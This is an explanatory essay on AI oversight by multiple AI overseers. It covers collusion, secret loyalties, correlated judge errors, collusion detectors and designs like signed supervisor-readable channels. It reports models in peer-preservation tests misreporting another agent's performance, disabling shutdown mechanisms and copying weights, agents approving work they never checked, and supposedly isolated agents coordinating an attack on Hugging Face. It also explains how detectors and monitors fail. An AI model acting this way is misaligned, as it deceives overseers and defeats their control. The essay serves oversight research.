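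He would also give AI systems jobs in which lying achieves little. Some search programs, for example, use an AI's suggestions to decide where to look but check every answer by conventional means. A bad suggestion slows the search without making the result wrong. Similarly, if an AI proposes two factors of a large number, anyone can check them by multiplying. Nobody can check a medical treatment or a defence policy that way, although Christiano thinks that in almost every field, verifying an answer is much easier than coming up with one.

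### The colonial analogy

Writers who expect AI systems to collude often compare them to the European empires, whose bitter rivalry did not protect Africa or China from them. In 1884 and 1885 the empires met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming African territory, without inviting any African rulers. In 1900 eight powers sent troops to put down the Boxer uprising in China, and by 1914 several of them were at war with each other.

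One explanation is that the powerful negotiate with each other far more often than with the weak. Suppose a local ruler secretly offers to help one empire trap another. Even if the two empires dislike each other, they may talk a dozen times before the first meets the ruler again, and the first may reveal the ruler's offer in exchange for a concession elsewhere. The second can then offer the first more than the ruler could.

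The usual reply is that the empires did fight each other, in repeated and destructive wars, and that local peoples gained or lost a good deal depending on which side they chose. After 1701 the Iroquois Confederacy in North America stayed largely neutral between France and Britain, and both sought its support. Siam, which lay between British and French colonies, stayed independent but had to give up land to both. But the Iroquois lost most of their bargaining power once France surrendered its mainland territories in 1763, and many peoples who had fought alongside a European power, such as the Tlaxcalans in Mexico, became its subjects. Rivalry between empires protected weaker peoples only while it lasted and while those peoples had something to offer.

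People are in a better position than colonised Africans were in one respect, because developers choose how AI systems are trained and which channels connect them, at least to begin with. Africans could not control how French and British ministers were educated or stop them from talking to each other. People may be worse off in another respect, because AI systems might be able to copy themselves and read each other's minds, which the empires could not do. The analogy gives a good reason not to rely on rivalry alone, but it gives little evidence about whether Drexler's other conditions would hold.

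It also shows that powers can balance each other without helping those outside the balance. The diplomats in Berlin respected many of each other's claims, but this did not protect the people living on the land they claimed. The Foresight Institute, which promotes new technologies, hopes that a variety of AI systems will recreate the checks and balances of the US constitution. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) replies that such systems might restrain each other well enough but still treat people the way an unchecked government would.

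### Overseers with a secret loyalty

These arguments all concern AI systems with goals of their own, but overseers might also fail because they faithfully serve the wrong person. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that the head of an AI company or, less likely, an official or a foreign power could give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they appear to work for their users while advancing one person's interests. Better methods for controlling AI systems' goals would make this easier.

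Forethought, a research organisation, describes how such a loyalty could spread. A company first replaces most of its researchers with AI systems that obey its chief executive. The executive orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation does the same to its successors. Eventually a government or an army buys systems descended from them. Outside auditors may find nothing because the company has kept its most capable AI for itself or has not let them see the training data and the inside of the model.

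In oversight, this would be collusion with the actor, though no overseer would need a bribe. Twenty AI overseers secretly loyal to the head of the company they were watching would not have to predict each other, trust each other or divide any gains. Drexler's limits on memory and communication would do little good, because the overseers could all protect the same person without coordinating. The most helpful condition would be diversity of origin. Suppose each developer has a one in five chance of having produced a secretly loyal model, and one honest overseer is enough to raise the alarm. Five overseers from a single developer would all be compromised one time in five. Five overseers from different developers would all be compromised about once in 3,000 times, if the developers' problems were unrelated and each loyalty served the same person.

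Forethought therefore advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and developers to let several independent groups test their models. This may be hard to do. Forethought itself counted only three companies that had ever led a demanding test of scientific knowledge by April 2025, and it expected rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers. Products that look diverse to a buyer may also be built on one company's model, and they would then share any loyalty hidden in it.

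The danger is still mostly a forecast. In 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because this took a lot of skilled work by people who might reveal it. It also said that detection methods could keep pace. A loyalty would be easier to hide once AI systems did that work themselves, so it is worth tracking how many people still understand how a company trains its models.

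### Observations that would favour each side

Researchers could test parts of this dispute well before any overseer becomes superintelligent. They could plant flaws that would benefit a group of AI overseers and reward any overseer that reported them. Drexler would expect at least one overseer to report nearly every time if the systems came from different developers and had few ways to communicate. If reporting fell as the systems became more capable, despite those precautions, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares. It would also support them if overseers reported flaws when little was at stake but stopped as the potential gain grew.

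Researchers could separately test the claim that good reasoners converge by giving isolated systems a problem with many equally good answers and rewarding them for choosing the same one. If systems from different developers matched more often with each generation, even when they had different roles and information, collusion without communication would look much more plausible. If differences in role and information kept them from choosing the same answer, Drexler's case would be stronger. Researchers could also test Christiano's argument about training by comparing agents scored on each action with agents scored on the outcome of a long task. If only the second group learned to let thefts pass, Christiano would be right to worry less about collusion.

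It also matters whether AI systems learn to verify each other's intentions before people do, because that would give them the means of enforcement that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The most useful evidence about secret loyalties would come from contests in which one team hides a loyalty in a model and independent auditors, with no more access than real auditors get, try to find it.

Reporting the flaw would be weaker evidence than staying silent, because a system might report it only because it recognised the test. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the worst betrayal to come late, so a long run of honest reports need not contradict their view. Drexler could likewise blame any collusion on poor design. Both sides' claims would be easier to judge if they said in advance which systems they expected to stay silent, and under which conditions.

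## What tests and incidents show about present AI systems

Researchers have not yet run most of the tests that could settle the argument over collusion between overseers. They know more about errors that overseers share, which are easier to measure because they involve no hidden goals and no agreement between the overseers.

### How shared errors add up

Suppose three AI overseers each miss 10 per cent of bad cases, and one objection is enough to stop the actor. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same bad case 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that in half of all cases, the overseers either all catch the problem or all miss it, while their mistakes remain independent in the other half. All three then miss 10 per cent of the bad cases in the first half and 0.1 per cent in the second, or about 5 per cent overall. Bad cases get past them about fifty times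 as often, although each overseer is as accurate as before.

Adding overseers hardly helps. Two such overseers would miss 5.5 per cent of bad cases, three would miss 5.05 per cent, and a hundred would still miss 5 per cent. The group can do better only if its members become more accurate or less alike. Halving either the individual miss rate or the share of cases on which they behave identically cuts the group's miss rate to roughly 2.5 per cent.

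The damage also depends on the alarm threshold.

| Overseers who must object | Bad cases missed if errors are independent | Bad cases missed if overseers behave as one half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 5.05% |
| Two | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| All three | 27.1% | 18.6% |

A threshold of one still misses the fewest bad cases, but it loses most of its advantage. Raising the threshold from one to two lets through 28 times as many bad cases when the overseers are independent, but only about a quarter more when they are this similar. If all three must object, similarity helps, because a single overseer is less likely to block the alarm by missing something the others saw.

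### How alike different models' mistakes are

In the largest comparison of models' mistakes, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On another set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance.

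Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when different companies had built them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance, since two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on most questions anyway. Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers. Harder questions did not seem to explain the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

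*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, so on most of the questions the majority got wrong, at least one model had the right answer but was outvoted. A rule that let any one model raise an alarm would have caught most of these mistakes, but it would also have produced more false alarms.

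### How many independent opinions a panel contains

An overseer that only passes or fails a case has just one possible wrong answer, so what matters is whether it errs on the same cases as the other overseers. Statisticians can treat a panel of *n* judges as equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. This correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together.

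Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families as judges. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli checked their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to no more than 2.6.

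All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The models were unanimous on 319 items, but only 91 per cent of those answers were right. The panel scored 72.0 per cent, about the same as its best member, and on two similar sets of questions the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Some of these mistakes are debatable, because Kohli deliberately drew a third of the items from those that people disagreed about most. But differences in difficulty explained only about 7 to 14 per cent of the panel's shortfall on the main set. In half of the cases that all nine models got wrong, they saw a contradiction where most people saw none, which looks more like a shared habit than bad luck. Kohli's equivalent figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8, so they too were far from fully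 independent, though more independent than the models.

Newer models from different companies still seem to make errors together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, could pick the better of two responses. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three models together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

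In the example of the three overseers, behaving as one on half of all cases amounts to a correlation of 0.5, which is close to what Hossain and colleagues measured. If three overseers each missed 8 per cent of bad cases and behaved as one on 56 per cent of those cases, about 4.5 per cent of bad cases would get past all three, compared with 0.05 per cent if the overseers were independent.

The three models did worse on comparisons from a dataset built for safety training. They were right 71 per cent of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68 per cent of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.60.

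Using overseers from several companies gave little protection against these errors. On the main set of questions, the most capable models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models from Google. The case for using several suppliers is stronger against secret loyalties, which someone has to put into a particular model, than against mistakes that may come from similar training data. Pairing one of the most capable models with a small, openly available one reduced the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate. A panel of six of the most capable models and five small ones scored 91.5 per cent, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

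Hossain and colleagues could not identify why the judges' errors were alike. Training small judges on preferences between responses did not make their errors more alike, so such training alone probably doesn't explain the similarity. They also warn against relying on the average correlation. If a few judges share a weakness that the others lack, the average can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. If an actor compromised a minority of a panel, the panel could therefore look more independent than an honest one.

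The same problem affects people judged by AI systems. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview from any of 20 employers, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the employers' choices had been unrelated.

### Judges that favour similar models

An overseer can also make the same errors as the actor it watches. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. When the questions were multiple choice and had known answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 per cent.

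Goel and colleagues found that all nine AI judges they tested gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After adjusting for the models' real accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. Using a judge from a different company therefore does not remove the bias if that judge makes similar mistakes.

A judge that shares a model's wrong belief will mark the resulting answer as right, even if it doesn't recognise the model as a relative or want to help it. Suppose an actor gets 30 questions out of 100 wrong and its overseer holds the same mistaken belief on 18 of them. The overseer will find at most 12 of the errors. Kim and colleagues found that judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones, so an overseer that is less accurate than its actor may mark more right answers as wrong, as well as missing real problems.

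These studies show a link between similarity and high marks but not its cause, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge. Testing the cause would require a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable. The evidence also comes mostly from exam questions and comparisons of responses, and an overseer that shares an actor's mistaken belief about chemistry might still notice that the actor had falsified a log.

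These tests also look too reassuring because none of the studies lets the actor choose the cases its overseers are likely to miss. In the example, the overseers miss 5 per cent of bad cases on average, but an actor that could tell which cases they would miss could attempt only those. An actor built on the same model as its overseers might find such cases by checking which of its own tricks it would have believed.

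### From hidden messages to protecting other models

An overseer colludes only if it notices something and lets it pass, so similar mistakes alone are not collusion. An early study, *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) by Motwani and colleagues, examined agents that communicate secretly to deceive other agents. They can do this through steganography, which means hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. In theory, these messages can be impossible to detect from the text alone, so an overseer that reads everything the agents write may still miss them.

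Developers have since seen AI agents collude without being asked to. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) lists examples among agents trained against an overseer, AI trading agents, and agents that reviewed each other's work. The reviewing agents are the most similar to the overseers discussed here.

A model may also protect another model without the two having agreed to it. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues tested whether eight models would carry out tasks that led to another AI agent being shut down. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, describes the tests in detail.

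In one of the tests, a fictional company asks the model to write a financial report on the other agent. The accounts show a loss, so the company's rules require a grade of C, which leads to shutdown. In another, the model marks 20 of the other agent's answers and has information showing that the company will shut the agent down if its average is below 80 per cent. In both tests, the model can give an honest grade or inflate it, as an overseer could in a real review.

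Before starting, the model checks its memory of past games with the other agent. These games were unrelated to the task and produced a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Nobody told the model to protect the agent, or that it would gain by doing so.

Every model tested sometimes protected the other agent by misreporting its performance, disabling the shutdown mechanism or trying to copy that agent's weights (the numbers that make up the model) to another server. Some behaved better when told that the company was watching. The models protected cooperative agents more often, up to 99 per cent of the time, but they also protected agents that had been uncooperative. Limiting an overseer's memory, as Drexler recommends, would remove its record of past favours but might not stop it from protecting other agents.

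The overseer is like the engineer if he had passed the faulty valves to save the plant manager's job, without taking payment. This isn't quite collusion with the actor, because the overseer gets nothing in return.

The cause is unclear. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers thought the models might be copying human behaviour, avoiding harm to others, or showing "something resembling AI solidarity". When other researchers repeated the work with five of the models, they also found more protection for cooperative agents, although some rates differed by more than 20 percentage points. They also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across four models, the employee received about as much protection as the AI agent, which suggests reluctance to cause harm more than loyalty to other AIs.

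An overseer that openly refuses to do its job has still failed, but it does less damage than one that files a false report, because the people in charge know they need another overseer. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes refused openly because they considered the shutdown unethical.

The follow-up study reproduced the behaviour in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two programs people use to run agents for real work. Its other tests include pairing models from different families, making the model choose between the other agent and a trusted person, and replacing the agent's weights with a customer database. The database test helps show whether the model is protecting the other agent or just saving a valuable file, as a careful employee might do before a server shuts down.

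### What collusion detectors respond to

If overseers can hide their messages, one option is to examine the models' internal activity with a probe, a small program that learns to recognise patterns in it. In early results on NARCBench, a test that Rose and colleagues published in 2026, probes had an AUROC score close to 1 for telling colluding groups of agents from honest ones. A detector that always ranks colluders above honest agents scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

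Mohsin and Rahman reported in November 2026 that such detectors mostly pick up whether an agent has been told to collude. In the earlier tests, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a detector could get a nearly perfect score by detecting the instruction, without measuring anything about what the agent had decided to do.

To separate the two, Mohsin and Rahman ran simulated committees of three to eight agents, mostly copies of the model Qwen3-14B. The agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between a fair option and one the colluders secretly favoured. Some agents received the colluders' instruction along with a note saying they had decided not to collude. Almost all of these agents refused in the private channel, so a good detector should not flag them as colluders.

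| What the detector had to tell apart | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, using the published method | 0.46 |
| Colluders and refusers, after training on refusers as well | 1.00 |
| The same, with the instruction and private messages removed | 0.61 |

The published method did no better than guessing. Training the detector on refusers seemed to fix this, but most of the improvement disappeared when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages and reran the detector on the same public statements. On a second task and two larger models, this removal lowered the score from about 1.00 to between 0.75 and 0.80, so the detector still found some signal. Removing text also gives the detector an unfamiliar kind of input, which may account for part of the drop.

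Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt another published detector because its code was not available. Their version flagged 88 per cent of colluders, 85 per cent of refusers and 76 per cent of agents that were coordinating honestly in private.

They found a separate problem with the timing of the earlier tests, which scored each discussion after the vote and counted collusion as successful only if every colluder had voted for the favoured option. A rule that simply checked for such votes scored 0.99, but there were no votes to check beforehand, when an alarm could still change the outcome. AI judges that read the public discussion scored 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it. In 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder had publicly argued for the favoured option before the vote, so even a perfect reader would have found little evidence.

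A fairer test is to give agents the same instruction and let them choose. Mohsin and Rahman's broader definition counts an agent as joining the scheme if it either agreed in private or voted for the favoured option. By that definition, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. Only 674 both agreed in private and voted for the option. These figures show that many copies of a fairly small model will collude when invited, but not how often an overseer would start a conspiracy, because every agent had received an invitation that gave it a motive.

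All the models had received the instruction, so a detector trained on these choices could not succeed by spotting it. The detector scored 0.98 at telling joiners from refusers, and 0.73 at telling colluders from refusers in the main test after Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction. Something in the models' activity therefore reflects the decision. But with false alarms limited to 1 per cent of honest discussions, the best version caught 45 per cent of attempts to collude. If one committee in a thousand were colluding, about 96 per cent of alarms would be false.

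They also trained some agents to pursue the favoured option without being instructed to. Their detectors ranked these agents well above honest ones. But at the settings used in the main test, the detector that responded mostly to instructions flagged more than a fifth of honest groups, and the one trained on choices caught only 14 per cent of colluding groups.

These weaknesses could help an actor divide its overseers without corrupting any of them. Suppose it invites every overseer to collude, and an honest one refuses. A detector that responds to the invitation may still flag that overseer, and whoever runs the system may remove it. Nobody has tested this, and a message from an actor might not affect a model the way the direct instructions in these experiments did. But people who use such detectors should at least check whether an accused overseer acted on the offer.

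### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to a METR report by Wijk and colleagues. About 700 took part in the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring system worked, and less to steal the answers.

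The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). About 500 of the agents on the board did not join the attack, but any objections they raised did not stop it.

The incident shows that a developer can wrongly believe that its agents are isolated. It doesn't show that a group of AI overseers would join forces against people, because these agents were not overseers and nobody had asked them to watch or report on each other. In the Google DeepMind experiment with mathematical proofs, some agents did warn others and file complaints.

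Agents are harder to isolate from one another when there are more of them. Suppose each agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way to reach the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.3 per cent with three agents and about 70 per cent with 1,200. Once one agent finds a way, the others may be able to use it too. Adding overseers makes a conspiracy harder if every one of them must keep silent, but it also raises the chance that one of them will open a channel.

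A hidden channel also makes the overseers' agreement less informative. If three isolated overseers all pass a plant, their agreement is some evidence that the plant is safe, although shared errors weaken it. If they have secretly conferred, two of them may have copied the third. Readers of the reports would then count one opinion as three, even if no overseer intended to deceive them.

*Law at the Speed of AI* reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The suit alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled the public about safety.

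### No direct test of an AI system dividing its overseers

No published experiment appears to have placed an AI system under several AI overseers and measured whether it tries to set them against each other. The studies of shared error include no actor trying to avoid detection. In the studies of models protecting other agents, a single model does the judging, and the agent facing shutdown never asks for help. The committee experiments include colluders, but nobody offers some members better terms than others or lies to members about what their colleagues think.

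Cason and Mui's laboratory game would be a good starting point. One AI system could play the leader, and others could play the two players who can stop it only by acting together. Researchers could then let the leader choose its own rewards, send private messages or alter what the two players wrote to each other. The results for students playing the leader would provide a human comparison.

Researchers would have to avoid telling the AI leader to divide the players. Otherwise, they would learn only that it can follow such an instruction, much as the early collusion detectors learned to recognise one. They would also need to vary the overseers, because if the leader fails to split two copies of the same model, the copies may trust each other, or they may have made the same choice without considering each other.

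## Designs that could keep AI overseers from splitting or colluding

Suppose the chemical company puts an AI agent in charge of its plant, and five AI overseers watch the agent. The agent tells each overseer that the other four have approved the valves. If the overseers can talk privately, they can catch the lie, but they can also agree not to check the valves.

People face the same conflict whenever they have to organise. Vitalik Buterin (2020) argues in *Coordination, good and bad* that coordination can let people overthrow a dictator, but can also let a small group profit at everyone else's expense. A design for several overseers should therefore help honest overseers unite against the actor without helping dishonest ones conspire against the people they serve.

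Designers can take advantage of conspirators' need to hide their plans from supervisors and to keep everyone who could expose them silent. Honest overseers don't mind if their supervisors read what they write, and they are better off if any one of them can raise the alarm. The table gives a rough judgement of eight designs. None appears to have been fully tested on AI overseers facing an actor that wants to split them.

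| Design | Protects against the actor? | Protects against collusion among overseers? | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to investigate a colleague's alarm | Yes | Yes, if someone checks the evidence | Pairs of AI agents |
| Overseers from different developers | Partly | Yes | AI judges and pricing agents |
| Appointment and pay outside the actor's reach | Yes | No | Pollution auditors |
| Random assignment | Yes, with a low alarm threshold | Yes | Pollution auditors |
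| Hiding from the actor who objected | Yes | No | Students and factory workers |
| A channel that supervisors can read but the actor can't | Yes | Better than a private channel | Students, without supervisors |
| Ban on separate terms with the actor | Partly | No | Wartime alliances |
| Rewards for reporting approaches | Yes | Yes | Price-fixing firms and simulated sellers |

### How many objections should stop the actor

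The alarm threshold determines how much the overseers need to coordinate. Suppose each of the five independently objects to 5 per cent of sound plans. The last column shows how likely each of the other four must be to object before one overseer's objection has an even chance of stopping the actor.

| Objections needed | Overseers the actor must silence | Sound plans stopped by mistake | Confidence needed in each colleague |
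|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22.6% | None |
| 2 | 4 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 39% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 61% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 84% |

If one objection is enough to stop a plan, the actor has to silence all five overseers, but they wrongly stop more than a fifth of sound plans (1 − 0.95⁵). If two must object, false alarms fall to a tenth of that rate and the actor still has to silence four. But an overseer who notices the faulty valves then needs another to object too, which gives the actor a reason to spread doubt. If three must object, false alarms almost disappear, but the actor has to silence only three. If all five must object, silencing one is enough.

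A higher threshold helps less when the overseers are similar. If the five act as a single overseer in half of all cases, a threshold of three stops about 2.6 per cent of sound plans, compared with 0.12 per cent if they always act independently.

A heavy punishment for the actor can also make overseers reluctant to report alone. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, model a potential offender and several potential victims who can report him. An offender facing severe punishment avoids abusing too many people at once, so each victim has reason to think the others have nothing to report. Victims then hesitate to come forward alone, their reports reveal very little, and crime becomes common. One remedy is a lighter punishment.

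*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) traces the same failure to adding up accusations about different acts to decide whether the defendant is guilty of something. The five overseers would have this problem if one watched the valves, another the pipes, and so on. The one who found a bad valve might reason that a careful agent would have left everything else in order, so nobody else would object. It would be safer to count objections only from overseers who have examined the same fault.

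### A duty to investigate

For example, a single objection could open an investigation without stopping the plant. The other four overseers would then have to examine the objector's evidence and tell the supervisors what they checked. The actor would still have to silence all five overseers to prevent an investigation. If the investigation clears up nine out of ten false alarms, the overseers would stop about 2.3 per cent of sound plans.

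The duty to investigate also helps a bystander who is afraid of provoking the actor. An overseer who investigates because the rules require it has not taken sides, so the actor learns less about whom to punish. However, the actor can use the time to try to influence the other four overseers. If three of them must agree before the group acts, the actor can let the investigation go ahead and try to sway its result. Unresolved alarms should therefore go to people outside the group, along with the objector's evidence.

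A greater danger is that the overseers claim to investigate but don't. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of AI agents with a similar duty. In each of ten rounds, each agent completed a task and then checked the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to approve the work only after reading the other's complete log. But the logs were typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long and the agents could exchange only about 1,000, so the rules required them to reject the work.

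After each round, the system told the agents whether their verdicts had matched the quality of the work. The work was right 87 per cent of the time, so an agent that followed the rule was usually told it had been wrong to reject the work. Agents began to justify breaking the rule in their private notes, and then approved work they hadn't checked. Shi and colleagues, who introduced the test in an earlier study, found that this happened in 93.6 per cent of runs across ten models.

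Luo and colleagues call this collusion, although the feedback alone can explain it, without the agents agreeing to anything or wishing to deceive anyone. A correct verdict earned 10 points, so approving without checking scored 8.7 points on average, and rejecting without checking scored 1.3. An extra penalty for approving bad work would have to be very large to make approving the worse choice. If a right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, and the peer is right with probability *p*, the extra penalty must exceed (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*). That is about 11 points when *p* is 87 per cent and 196 when it is 99 per cent. It is therefore hardest to keep overseers checking an actor that nearly always behaves well, and an actor could deliberately behave well for a long time.

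Their solution is to make the agents' scores depend on the evidence they received. During training, an agent that had not received the full log scored 0 for rejecting the work and −1 for approving it, whether or not the work was good. An agent that had the full log scored 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. This cut the share of rounds in which both agents approved without the full log from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent, with no detectable loss in performance on their own tasks. A trained agent also kept refusing to approve without the full log when its partner was untrained, which matters if one objection is enough to raise an alarm.

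When the researchers lifted the message limit so that the agents could send the log, approvals based on the full log rose from 40.5 to 50.5 per cent of verdicts, so the training had not just taught the agents to reject everything. But the reward worked because a program could compare the messages with the original log, character by character. Nobody has such a check for whether an overseer has understood a safety report. The partner also wasn't trying to deceive anyone, and a hostile actor might supply a complete but false log.

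Shi and colleagues found that giving agents less of their shared history also reduced the problem. Doing this with overseers would have a drawback, because an overseer without a memory can't tell when the actor repeats an earlier lie.

### Who the overseers are and who chooses them

Using overseers from different developers protects better against a shared secret loyalty than against shared mistakes. It may also make unspoken collusion harder. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites an experiment by Keppo and colleagues in which AI agents setting prices colluded less when there were more of them and their algorithms were more varied.

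Variety can also make honest overseers easier to split. Overseers that reason differently will find it harder to predict whether the others will object, so a mixed group needs a low alarm threshold or a good way to share evidence. A developer may also refuse to show its agents' transcripts to a competitor's model, and the competitor might gain from false alarms. A neutral body could run the competitor's model on its own computers and keep the transcripts there, but the developer would have to trust that body.

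Appointing an AI overseer involves choosing the model, writing its instructions, paying for its computing time and deciding when to retrain it or switch it off. An actor that controls any of these can influence the overseer without bribing it. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the people who train agents to perform well should not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion. The best evidence for independent appointment comes from the Gujarat trial, where auditors reported pollution much more accurately once the plants no longer chose or paid them, although the trial also changed other things.

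The main weakness of having a single body appoint the overseers is that it becomes the actor's next target, just as Qin turned to the royal courts when it couldn't beat their generals. That body could also install five copies of the same overseer to save money. If five bodies each appointed one overseer, the actor would have to win over more people, and no single decision would make all the overseers alike.

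Random assignment makes it harder for the actor to know whom to corrupt. Suppose a regulator has approved fifty AI systems and the actor has secretly won over ten. If the actor could choose its five overseers, it would choose five of those ten. If the regulator draws them by lot, all five will be corrupt about once in 8,400 draws, at least three 4.8 per cent of the time, and at least one 69 per cent of the time. Random assignment therefore protects well if one objection is enough to stop the actor, but poorly if all five overseers must object. The calculation also assumes that the actor can't corrupt all fifty systems in the same way. If they are copies of two or three models, a single trick may work on most of them.

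Frequent reassignment also disrupts collusion, because two overseers who may never meet again can't easily reward or punish each other. But it disrupts honest cooperation too. In Cason and Mui's experiment, joint resistance was rarest among players who met new partners every round and couldn't send messages. Overseers who work with strangers need some other reason to trust them, such as a signed record of what each has found. Idowu and colleagues suggest rotating both the models and their partners, but don't test the idea.

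### Hiding who objected

Joint resistance nearly tripled in Cason and Mui's experiment when the leader couldn't tell who had resisted. In other settings, leaving names off objections may not be enough to hide who made them. If only one overseer has seen the valves and the supervisors send an inspector the day after it objects, the agent can guess which overseer reported the problem. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel analyse this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*. If authorities respond too readily to a report, their response helps the offender work out whom to threaten, and people stop reporting.

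*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested a remedy at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. The researchers asked workers over the phone whether their supervisors had harassed them. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. Anyone accused of complaining could then blame the computer. The survey covered 2,245 workers, according to the researchers' account on VoxDev, an economics website.

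| Type of harassment | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Increase with random complaints | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.5% | 290% | 5.9% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 271% | 6.7% |
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% | 14.4% |

An employer who knows how many complaints the computer adds can still estimate how common harassment is. If the computer turns 20 per cent of answers into complaints, and 28 per cent of the records are complaints, then about 10 per cent of the workers really complained. But nobody can tell from a single record whether that worker complained.

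Adding random objections is awkward when the overseers' supervisors need to know whether a particular plan is sound. Suppose each of five overseers wrongly objects to 5 per cent of sound plans, and a computer then turns one approval in ten into an objection. If one objection were enough to stop a plan, the overseers would stop 54 per cent of sound plans. If three were needed, they would stop only 2.4 per cent, but the actor could then get a bad plan through by silencing three overseers instead of all five.

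Ordering extra investigations at random would take fewer resources. Suppose supervisors investigate 10 per cent of cases by lot, and an overseer objects in another 1 per cent. Only about one investigation in eleven then follows an objection, so the actor learns little from the start of an investigation about whether an overseer objected. The random investigations would also catch some cases that all the overseers had missed.

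Secrecy doesn't stop overseers from colluding with each other, and it protects lazy and corrupt overseers from public criticism. The supervisors should therefore see every vote, even if the actor sees only the result. AI overseers may also be hard to disguise. An agent that controls the plant's computers could notice which overseer had opened the valve records, or recognise an overseer by its writing. If the actor is the company that owns the computers, its overseers probably have to run somewhere else.

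### A channel that supervisors can read

Overseers could communicate through a channel that the actor can neither read nor alter, while human supervisors receive a complete copy of every message.

1. Each overseer records its own verdict and evidence before it sees anyone else's.
2. The system sends all the verdicts to all the overseers at the same time.
3. The overseers exchange evidence and may change their verdicts, but the original verdicts stay on record.
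4. The supervisors receive every verdict and message, including the drafts that the overseers changed.

Each message carries a number, which shows whether an earlier message is missing, and a digital signature, which only the sender can produce but anyone can check. If the agent falsely tells one overseer that the other four have approved the valves, that overseer can detect the lie by looking for their signatures. Recording verdicts before the discussion also lets the supervisors see how many overseers found a fault independently and how many were persuaded by a colleague.

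The laboratory experiments support part of this, since even non-binding promises made joint resistance more common. But no supervisors read the students' messages, and the leaders could not forge them.

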